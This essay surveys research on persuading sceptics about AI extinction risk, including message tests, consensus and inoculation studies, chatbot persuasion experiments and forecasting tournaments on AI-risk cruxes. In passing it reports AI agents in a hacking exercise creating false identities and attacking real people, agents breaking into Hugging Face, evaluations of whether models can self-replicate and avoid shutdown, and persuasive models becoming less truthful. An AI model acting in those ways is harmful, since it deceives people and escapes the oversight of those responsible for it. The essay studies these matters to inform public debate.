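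Engagious's results for conservatives may already be out of date, because the focus groups met a few weeks before President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Conservatives who have since heard that from a politician they trust may react differently to the same account of Hugging Face.

### How a message can calm one fear and raise another

Some campaigners want people to think less about AI takeover because they believe the topic distracts from biased decisions by existing software. The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies communication about social issues, tested messages for this purpose. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends describing AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, then adding that it isn't aware or conscious the way humans are.

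The main evidence comes from three online experiments with 7,867 American adults. Some participants read a short text for at least 30 seconds, while a control group went straight to the questions. The researchers measured how well people understood AI and its biases, and whether they supported policies to prevent harm. An explanation of how data reflect society made people more aware that biased AI can hurt poor and minority communities. A metaphor comparing AI to an amplifier weakened the belief that AI is objective, but had only a marginal effect on understanding of harm to people of colour. FrameWorks's recommendations describe these effects but don't give their size.

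The recommended definition also changed how people talked about takeover. In interviews and focus groups, participants who had said that AI might one day take over seemed reassured to learn that it wasn't conscious. They began to describe AI as a technology that humans control. FrameWorks counts this as a success and describes the fears as "unrealized dystopian concerns".

Someone worried about loss of control would call the message a failure, because it reassured participants with a fact about consciousness that has little bearing on the danger they feared. The usual argument for that danger requires a system to pursue a goal, not to be conscious.

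The FrameWorks Institute also ran these experiments well before publishing them, between July 2022 and March 2023. The first began before ChatGPT was released, and all three ended before the 2023 statement on extinction. Telling people that AI finds patterns in data might be less reassuring now that they can read about AI agents breaking into companies.

A message can also work when its facts are wrong. FrameWorks gives the example of health insurers' software that treats low past spending as a sign of high risk and so denies care to Black patients. It reports that examples of this kind helped its focus groups see AI as a matter of social justice. In the best-known real case, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed in 2019, the software instead treated low spending as a sign of good health, and so failed to offer extra help to Black patients who were sicker than it predicted. A sceptic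 who knew the real case would have good reason to distrust the whole message.

### Whether to lead with extinction or present harms

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners who fear extinction start with jobs and children instead, because these subjects are more likely to get people involved. They argue that once enough people demand action, governments will adopt measures that also reduce the catastrophic risks. The essay on extinction and first sentences makes the same case and suggests that interest in one danger can lead to interest in others. For example, a parent who learns why a chatbot isn't reliably safe for children may start to wonder about AI in other settings.

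The essay's main precedent is Britain's Online Safety Act. The death of a teenager, Molly Russell, drew attention to harmful content on Instagram, and the resulting campaign helped produce a law that covers much more than the original problem. The government has since extended the rules to AI chatbots. The essay argues that laws about present harms can require testing, incident reports and independent oversight, which would also help with the most advanced AI.

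One of the two main objections is that the campaign may win the wrong policies. People who join over their electricity bills may be satisfied when the data centre moves to another county, and those who join over their jobs may accept a retraining grant. Neither result would help anyone find out whether a new model could escape human control. The other is that the Online Safety Act is a single success, chosen with hindsight, and the essay itself calls the claim that such laws will help to govern advanced AI "unproven".

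The other objection is that the approach hides what campaigners think. The essay says "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones", meaning that campaigners can work with people who don't share their beliefs. That is fine if everyone knows what the others want. But a family that joins a campaign about chatbots, and later discovers that its leaders mainly cared about superintelligence, may feel used. Opponents can also read published advice about which worries attract the most support. David Sacks already describes AI warnings as a coordinated operation, and a campaign that conceals its main concern would give him better evidence.

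Campaigners can honestly lead with present harms if they care about those harms too. A good check is whether they would still want the policy if it did nothing to prevent extinction. If they would want safer chatbots for children anyway, they can campaign for them sincerely. Otherwise, they should probably say what they are really worried about.

Engagious found that an honest message can include both present problems and future catastrophe. It recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, followed by the Hugging Face attack, future catastrophe, and finally proposed laws. The audience then hears about the risk of catastrophe before anyone asks for its support. Engagious doesn't report testing the same material in a different order, so the order may matter less than the Hugging Face story.

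Participants in its July groups supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe, which makes the dispute less important. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for a crisis. Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" in general than of these specific measures. If this support holds in a larger sample, campaigners could argue for government testing without first persuading people that extinction is likely or pretending that the policy is about something else.

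Britain may be similar. Diffusion's *UK Compass*, based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, found that the public overwhelmingly favours more active regulation. Where most people already support a policy, a better message can't raise support much. The harder task is to make them care enough for politicians to notice, and messages about environmental damage and jobs do that better.

The best message also depends on the audience. According to the essay, ControlAI, a campaign group with three full-time staff, used warnings of extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. A politician in a private meeting has time for a longer argument and doesn't have to be angry to sign a statement. The London march combined messages, with PauseAI's speakers talking about extinction and others talking about different harms. Frieda Lurken,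 a co-founder of Pull the Plug, told Transformer that the two concerns "don't have to be played out against each other".

### Few tests involve committed sceptics

These tests provide little evidence about how to persuade someone who has considered the argument for AI risk and rejected it. Most sampled the general public, which includes many people who are already worried and many who have hardly thought about the subject. Engagious recruited by political ideology, but conservatives and liberals alike may fear AI or dismiss the danger. The Harvard audience was unusually worried before it arrived.

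The Harvard survey comes closest to showing whether doubters are harder to persuade. People's estimates before the event did not significantly predict who would change their mind, but with only 89 people, the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Someone who spends an evening listening to the argument is also probably more open to it than someone who dismisses it in a newspaper column.

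Different sceptics would probably need different messages. If someone rejects the extinction statement because other problems seem more important, a message about jobs might win their support for regulation without changing their view of extinction. It would not answer someone like Pinker, who thinks the reasoning is wrong. He would want evidence about a particular step in the argument, and he might see a switch to a more appealing subject as an attempt to avoid the question.

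A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could recruit several hundred people who reject the 2023 statement, ask each for their main reason, and randomly assign each person to read a reply to that reason, a message about present harms, or an article on an unrelated subject. They could then measure belief, support for specific policies, and petition signatures separately, and ask again a few months later.

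## Correcting misleading claims: expert consensus, advance warnings and dialogue

Some people doubt AI risk because they have a fact wrong. Someone who thinks no company is trying to build AI with general intelligence, for example, needs a correction, not a more appealing message about jobs or children. Psychologists have developed three ways to correct such mistakes, mainly through work on climate change, vaccines and conspiracy theories. They tell people how many experts agree, warn them about a misleading argument before they encounter it, or discuss each person's reasons with them individually.

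These techniques suit questions that have a known answer. Some questions in the dispute about AI do, but the chance of a catastrophe is unknown.

### From expert agreement to policy support

A consensus message tells people how many experts agree on something. The standard example is that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing global warming. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The Gateway Belief Model*, describe how such a message should work:

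1. It raises people's estimate of how many scientists agree.
2. People with a higher estimate become more convinced that warming is real and human-caused, and worry about it more.
3. Because they are more convinced and worried, they give more support to public action.

They tested this on 6,301 Americans, who on average guessed that only about 67% of climate scientists agreed. Half of the participants read the 97% figure, along with questions about smartwatches and a *Star Wars* film to disguise the purpose, and the rest sorted words. The results fitted the model, and conservatives were more likely than liberals to move towards the scientists' view. People whose estimates rose also tended to worry more, but the researchers could randomise only who read the message, so this doesn't prove that the new estimate caused the worry.

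Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested the message on a more international sample in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. The study had 10,527 participants, some of whom read a different message. The table gives the effects of the 97% message in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 |
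| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 |
| Worry | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

An effect of 0.47 means that if you picked at random one person who had read the message and one who hadn't, the reader would give the higher estimate about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The figure is 53% for belief in human causation and barely above 50% for public action.

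The participants were recruited through social media, about two-thirds had degrees, and they already guessed that 85% of scientists agreed, so the message had little to correct. The American study did find a direct effect on support for action. The message did not alienate conservatives in either study.

### What a consensus message about AI could say

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments on consensus messages about beneficial uses of AI. The messages led readers to think that more scientists agreed, and this was associated with more hope and more favourable beliefs about AI. Through that hope and those beliefs, the messages indirectly increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness of it. Because the experiments concerned beneficial uses, they are not evidence that a consensus message can convince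 anyone of a danger. An AI company could use the same technique to reassure people.

Someone who wanted to raise concern would struggle to find a number that didn't mislead readers. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%. A campaigner could truthfully write that half of researchers put the chance at 5% or more, while a sceptic could write that half put it at 5% or less, and readers would probably come away with opposite impressions. Karanam, using a different survey of AI researchers, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not".

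Većkalov's team also tested a weaker consensus by telling some participants that 88% of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis, in addition to the 97% figure. Adding this did not increase worry or support for action. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that 88% may not be high enough, because even a little dissent can weaken a consensus message. Participants had already guessed 84%, so they also learned little from the figure. No comparable majority of AI experts thinks a takeover is likely.

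Campaigners would probably do harm by claiming more expert agreement than exists. People treat agreement as a sign that experts are right, which is more reasonable when the experts examined the evidence independently than when they chose to sign an open letter. A sceptic can also answer a claimed consensus by naming a few eminent dissenters, and the audience may then distrust the campaigners' accurate claims too.

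Experts do agree on some narrower points. Saeri and colleagues found that their panel assigned the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to AI developers and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators. A message reporting this agreement would be honest, but it would give a sceptic no reason to think extinction more likely.

### Inoculation against misleading arguments

Inoculation means warning people in advance of a misleading argument and showing how it misleads. The name comes from vaccination, in which a weakened dose prepares the body for the real infection. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, used a real example, the Oregon Petition. Its website claims that more than 31,000 American scientists deny there is evidence that carbon dioxide will cause catastrophic warming. Their detailed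 version went roughly like this:

- The warning: politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to make the public think climate scientists disagree.
- The misleading technique: a long list of people with science degrees makes a fringe opinion look like a serious split among experts.
- The refutation: fewer than 1% of the signatories have a background in climate science, and some signatures are fake, including Charles Darwin's and those of members of the Spice Girls.

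The 2,167 participants estimated the level of scientific agreement before and after reading.

| What people read | Change in estimated agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Neither message (they solved a word puzzle) | +0.4 |
| The 97% message | +19.7 |
| The petition | −9.0 |
| The 97% message, then the petition | −0.5 |
| The 97% message, a short general warning, then the petition | +6.5 |
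| The 97% message, the detailed version, then the petition | +12.7 |

The petition eliminated the effect of the consensus message. The short warning preserved about a third of that effect, and the detailed version preserved about two-thirds. These are changes in what people thought scientists believe, measured immediately afterwards, so they don't show a comparable change in people's own views.

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, repeated the experiment but made some participants wait before they saw the petition. Compared with a control group, inoculation raised estimates of agreement by 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after 8 days and 0.28 after 29 days. A game in which players spread invented fake news had an initial effect of 0.78, but the effect was no longer statistically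 significant nine days later.

Maertens and colleagues found that protection lasted longest in people who remembered what they had read. Repeating the lesson after about a week helped people remember it. The effect after 29 days was 0.48 with the repeat, but the difference from a single lesson was not statistically significant.

Inoculation suits AI better than consensus messages do, because it only requires a definitely bad argument to warn people about. A teacher can explain why a petition is weak evidence without knowing how much the planet will warm. The teacher could also warn students that people will cite a chatbot's silly mistake as proof that AI can't be dangerous. The July hacking exercise is a good counterexample, because agents that were far from perfect still attacked real people.

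The lesson about petitions also applies to people who worry about AI risk. A reader who had learned from the Oregon Petition would ask how many of the people who signed the open letters Yampolskiy cites study the subject, and how many experts declined to sign.

People can also use advance warnings to protect a bad argument. When David Sacks talks about a "Doomer Industrial Complex", he gives his listeners a reason to dismiss the next warning about AI risk, whatever the evidence for it. A campaign that only tells people AI companies will lie to them does much the same. An honest inoculation has to explain what is wrong with a particular argument, and attacking someone's motives doesn't do that.

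### Conversations with a language model

In a conversation, people can respond to the reason someone actually gives for disagreeing, whereas the writer of a leaflet has to guess it. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo, a now outdated model, argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average and the effect had not faded two months later, although many psychologists had thought that such people were nearly immune to evidence.

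*AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* reports a follow-up with 955 participants in which conversations with the model still reduced conspiracy beliefs when the researchers called it a human expert. This suggests that the model's success depended more on its arguments than on people seeing a machine as neutral.

Results on climate change have been less durable. Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, describe two earlier studies in which conversations with ChatGPT reduced climate scepticism. In one, about 36% of the effect remained after a month, and in the other it vanished after two weeks. Their own experiment involved 1,201 Americans already concerned about the climate. A chatbot with specialist climate knowledge helped them rank actions by carbon saved, though not significantly better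 than a web search did. However, people who talked to the chatbot were more willing to take high-impact actions than those who searched the web. Support for climate policies didn't change, but it was already about 85 out of 100.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured behaviour as well as attitudes in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a model that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, while a control group discussed a neutral topic. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

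The versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Models that focused on facts about the issue were among the best at changing attitudes, but they raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. A mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. The correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing was close to zero, but it was based on only 15 versions in one experiment and 8 in the other, so a moderate link could have gone undetected.

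Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If this holds for AI, a factual conversation might make sceptics less sceptical, but a campaign that measured its success by signatures would mostly be counting people who already agreed with it. The researchers also paid participants, and few sceptics will talk to a chatbot for seven minutes without payment.

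### Using AI to argue about AI

A language model's statements about the dangers of language models are easy to distrust, because its developer decides how it talks about the subject and has money at stake. A worried person can dismiss its reassurances as advertising, and a sceptic who thinks warnings about AI are marketing can dismiss its warnings too. Hiding that the speaker is an AI might avoid this reaction, but it would be deceptive, and people who found out would have good reason to distrust the next warning.

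It would also be hard to check whether the model had argued well. Investigators have established a great deal about the September 11 attacks, so a researcher can check what a model says about them. Nobody can do that for a claim that the chance of extinction is 2% or 20%. A model could move people towards either number by selecting accurate facts, and it might also state false ones. Hackenburg and another group of researchers reported in 2025 that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less truthful.

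If a chatbot can talk thousands of people out of their doubts about AI risk in a few minutes, that ability is itself a reason to worry about AI.

The Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* was a conversation between two people, so it doesn't show how an audience would react to a machine. A more defensible use of AI would be to ask a model for the best case for each side, publish the instructions, and compare its answers with those of a rival company's model. That might help people understand the dispute, but it wouldn't reliably move them in the direction a campaigner wants.

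### How much climate messages change

*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten best-known strategies on 13,544 Americans. Comparing them in the same experiment makes a single chance result less likely to mislead. Six strategies changed more than one attitude, by 1 to 4 percentage points, with little difference between the political parties. None increased donations to environmental causes. According to ScienceUpFirst, the most successful message combined the scientific consensus with an advance warning about false claims that scientists disagree.

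*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports tests of 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The effects were again small and largely limited to people who were not sceptics. Gloomy messages increased people's willingness to share information online the most, but other approaches worked better for changing beliefs and policy support. Participants could also do a tedious task to have real trees planted. None of the approaches increased how much of the task they did, and half reduced it. Some participants may have been tired from the earlier exercise, or felt they had already done enough.

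Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that in this study the consensus message raised policy support in Romania and lowered it in Canada. With 63 countries, a few odd results will occur by chance, and the 27-country test found no sign that the effect on policy support varied between countries. Campaigners should still hesitate to assume that a message that worked in one country will work in another.

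Messages may work better if their designers aim to prompt action from the start. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested ways to increase public, political and financial advocacy. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that the study covered 17 approaches and 31,324 participants, and that positive messages were the most successful. In the British trial of messages about AI, by contrast, anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

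If messages about AI have similar effects, a good one might change opinion by a few points for a few weeks. That could matter in a close vote, but it won't make a convinced sceptic start campaigning.

### Baum's proposals for countering misinformation

Seth Baum's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), which predates most of this evidence, proposed ways to deal with false claims about superintelligence. It put prevention ahead of correction because people tend to keep relying on false information after it is corrected. In one kind of experiment, people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire and then learned that there had been no chemicals. They accepted the correction but still named the chemicals as the cause when they retold the story.

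Later results only partly support Baum. Prevention works, but the protection fades quickly. Costello's conversations suggest that correction can work better than he feared if it addresses the believer's own reasons.

Baum also advised experts to work towards a consensus and then publicise it. He admitted that there was "rather little consensus" at the time, and insisted that any agreement should come from the best possible analysis. He was right to put analysis and agreement before publicity, but he probably expected too much from the publicity. He cited studies in which consensus messages raised support for climate policy, but this effect did not appear across the 27 countries.

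Baum's most aggressive proposal was to damage the reputations of prominent people who make false statements. There is some evidence that this can work. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent American state legislators letters about the damage a bad rating from fact-checkers could do, and those legislators were less likely to make false statements. Baum suggested spreading the message that "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI". Pinker had said that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build artificial general intelligence, and that the concept was barely coherent. A survey had counted 45 such projects, and there was one at Pinker's own university.

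Pinker was wrong about the projects, but whether the concept is coherent is a philosophical question that counting projects cannot settle. Baum called both claims clearly false, so even his chosen example mixes an error with an opinion. Baum also warned that public criticism can damage relationships and that professional contrarians may enjoy it. The 2026 exchange between Pinker and Alexander, which was partly about who had insulted whom, suggests he was right to worry.

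Baum hoped that employees would put pressure on companies that spread misinformation, as Google's staff had over Project Maven, a military AI project. Employees may think this is riskier now that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers, whatever the real reason. He expected little from the law, because the American government's case against the tobacco companies took ten years from filing to a ruling on appeal.

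A more modest proposal from Baum still holds up. He wanted journalists to cover open questions, such as what governments should regulate, and to stop staging debates about settled facts. Readers would still get a debate, and nobody would first have to prove the sceptics wrong about extinction.

### Who decides what is misinformation

Baum counts a claim as misinformation if it is false now or people later find it false. On this definition, one side of every live debate is already spreading misinformation, although nobody knows which side. In one of his examples, about safety testing, Nick Bostrom worries that a dangerous AI could fool its testers until it was too late, while the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects it to give itself away early. Baum says that, for any given system, one of these views must be misinformation. It would be better to call the wrong view a mistake. If people risk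 being accused of misinformation whenever they guess wrong, they will keep their guesses to themselves, and others won't be able to test them.

The definition matters more once somebody has the power to enforce it. *Misleading Panic over Misinformation*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a 2023 poll in which 55% of Americans wanted the federal government to restrict false information online. The institute prefers to counter false claims through free debate, and recent events support its caution in the case of AI. In September 2026 the US president called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, so officials with the power to remove false claims about AI might well have started by removing warnings about its risks. A government convinced of the danger could have used the same power to remove the claims of sceptics such as Pinker.

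Letting software decide would not remove the problem. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* argues that people who challenge one another's claims in public may regulate information better than AI systems do. The argument is stronger when the claims are about AI, because a company's model would be judging claims about the company's own product.

Corrections therefore suit claims that anyone can check, such as what an agent did during a test, how many researchers answered a survey or what a bill would require. Someone who thinks a forecast of extinction risk is too high or too low has to argue for a different estimate, and should say what evidence would change their mind.

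## Structured disagreement between sceptics and worried experts

It is hard to say what evidence would change one's mind. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies how to make better predictions, paid 22 people to spend eight weeks trying to do this for AI risk. Half of them doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe this century, and the other half were worried that it might. By the end, each side could explain the other's arguments well, but their typical estimates of the risk still differed by more than a factor of 100.

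### The 2022 tournament

The project was a follow-up to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute had run from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes 169 participants, some of them experts on particular dangers and the others superforecasters, who are generalists with a tested record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. The rules rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a reason to listen as well as argue.

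AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed after the tournament. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

Some readers blamed the format. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never met the arguments for AI risk before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

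### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

The 2023 project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree jointly design the questions that would test their views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how they ran it. They also published a paper on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

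The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The worried group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. All 22 participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either that humanity died out, or that the population stayed below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

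The researchers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century, and most of the sceptics questioned outside experts in seminars. Everyone argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Both had to summarise the other's view and then look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind on the larger dispute. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four that took about an hour each. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

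| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics were less persuasive than the fall from 25% to 20% suggests. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began, and politicians were starting to talk about regulation.

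Participants in adversarial collaborations rarely convert to the other side's view. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave an answer the researchers classed as "complicated". Scholars who disagree about an existing phenomenon can run an experiment together, but the people arguing about extinction could not, so they exchanged arguments and received little new evidence.

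### Four explanations for the gap

There is some evidence against the simplest explanation for the disagreement, that the two sides hadn't understood each other. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments for both sides, and the lists matched well. For example, the worried group correctly reported that sceptics think killing every human is very hard and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. Moderate seems right, because the researchers judged the lists themselves, and a person can repeat an argument accurately without having thought hard about whether it is true. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

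The two sides expected different things to happen by 2030, but this explained little of the gap between their estimates. Several popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their estimate at all on learning that American economic growth had averaged 4% a year, that the US government had made testing of AI systems compulsory, or that AI had become a partisan issue.

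Expectations about the more distant future explained more of the disagreement. At a participant's suggestion, the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. The two sides nearly agreed on how likely such outcomes were over the next thousand years.

| Period | Worried participants | Sceptics |
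|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers.)

Both groups also thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The sceptics' median was 90% and the worried group's was 88%. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2450, while the median worried participant expected this by 2045. The sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

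Timing is part of the dispute but not all of it, because the two groups nearly agree only when outcomes milder than extinction are counted. The worried group put the chance that AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100 at 12%, and the sceptics put it at 0.02%. Nobody has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, so a figure of 20% for the period after 2200 may mean little more than "quite possible".

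Rosenberg and colleagues also think the two groups' worldviews differed on more than AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone, while the worried group thought it was that people will go on living safely beside something much more intelligent.

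The researchers inferred most of this from participants' comments, so it is more an impression than a measurement. The clearest numerical support comes from a question about what would happen if, by 2030, at least three of five well-known AI safety researchers said their estimates of catastrophe had halved. The median worried participant would lower their estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. One sceptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". Each group would pay most attention to changes of mind among people who currently agreed with it.

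### How much a crux is worth

A valuable crux has to be both important and uncertain. Almost anyone would be alarmed to learn that an AI system had killed a hundred thousand people, but someone who is almost certain this will not happen by 2030 can expect to learn little by waiting to see whether it does.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. This person finds a crux that has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the two later estimates average to the present one:

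(0.20 × 6.2%) + (0.80 × 29.7%) = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

They have to. If they averaged 20%, the person would already expect to be less worried later and should lower the estimate now.

The expected shift is the average distance the estimate will move, in either direction. It would fall by 18.8 percentage points or rise by 4.7:

(0.20 × 18.8) + (0.80 × 4.7) = 3.76 + 3.76 = 7.52 percentage points

For comparison, learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would move a 25% estimate up by 75 points or down by 25, an average of 37.5 points when weighted by probability. Resolving the crux would move the estimate a fifth as much on average.

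The institute uses a logarithmic measure, which gives more weight to changes in very low estimates than percentage points do. The value of moving from an estimate *p* to a new estimate *q* is

*q* × log(*q* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*))

Averaged over the two outcomes and using base-10 logarithms, the crux scores about 0.013. The oracle, which gives certainty, scores 0.244, so the crux scores only about 5% as much. For the median worried participant, the most useful question on the list also reached about 5% of the oracle's score. For the median sceptic the figure was nearly 10%, but a sceptic who puts the probability at 0.1% has much less uncertainty to remove.

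### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

A question can be informative for both sides without narrowing their disagreement. The question that did most to narrow it was whether METR or a similar group of evaluators would find, by the end of 2030, that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild".

Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every worried participant, which gave 121 pairs. They report the figures for the median pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

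| Situation | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer is known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Evaluators don't find them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the discovery a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combined into about 22%. The expected gap is therefore (0.22 × 30.3) + (0.78 × 19.2), or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. The institute's published figure, a 5.35% reduction, comes from measuring disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

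Finding the dangerous abilities would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. The expected agreement comes from Yael being somewhat reassured if several more years passed without such a discovery.

The effect was small partly because of arithmetic. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect a better than 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, since a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Most of the century also comes after 2030. The two sides also wanted to know different things. The worried group cared most about alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power.

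The sceptics said that demonstrations would sway them more than theory, and their forecasts support this. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. That is well below the worried group's 20%, but one sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." If experts agreed on a theoretical solution to alignment, the worried group's median estimate would drop to 2%, while the sceptics' wouldn't change.

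People may not predict their own reactions well. One question was about two AI disasters, the second much worse than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant said such disasters would raise their estimate to 37%. When the group spent about an hour on almost the same question, the median answer was 17%, lower than before any disaster. Worried participants also said that most new AI policies would barely affect their estimates, yet three of them lowered theirs during the project because politicians had become interested.

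Participants also sometimes disagreed about whether a piece of evidence raised or lowered the risk. Ten said a year of economic growth above 15% would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign of how dangerous AI had become.

The researchers did not ask how people would respond to several surprises together. This omission matters because a model that could copy itself would probably have other alarming abilities too, and their combined effect on a sceptic might be much larger than 5% of the gap.

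### The leading crux in 2026

The question about dangerous abilities stays open until the end of 2030, but there is already evidence on parts of it. In December 2025, AISI reported that two leading models succeeded in more than 60% of its tests of skills needed for self-replication, although it thought a real attempt was unlikely to work. In July 2026, agents in AISI's hacking exercise created false identities and acted against real people, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

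These results aren't enough for a yes, which would require an evaluator to conclude that a model could do everything the question lists, under real conditions or in a close simulation of them. Breaking into a company shows that an agent can attack a target, but not that it could make working copies of itself, obtain the computing power to run them and survive attempts to switch it off.

Even so, the median sceptic in 2023 put the chance of a yes at only 1%, which now looks too low. Suppose a sceptic today thinks the chance is 20% and otherwise keeps the 2023 answers. Their estimate of catastrophe should then be (0.20 × 1%) + (0.80 × 0.1%), or 0.28%. That is almost three times the original figure but still far below the worried experts' 20%.

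AI has apparently settled another of the forecasting questions. Participants forecast whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving at least one of a set of famous mathematical problems, including the remaining Millennium Prize problems. An OpenAI model has since solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, and in November 2026 mathematicians used AI to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. The sceptics had thought a solution more likely than the worried group did, at 20% against 10%. But the question was a poor crux, because the median sceptic's risk estimate would be 0.12% with a solution and 0.10% without one, and a solution would make the worried group slightly less worried. A sceptic who is unmoved by the mathematical results of 2026 is therefore not necessarily changing their standard of evidence after the fact.

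### How earlier forecasts scored

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions from the original tournament. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
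| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
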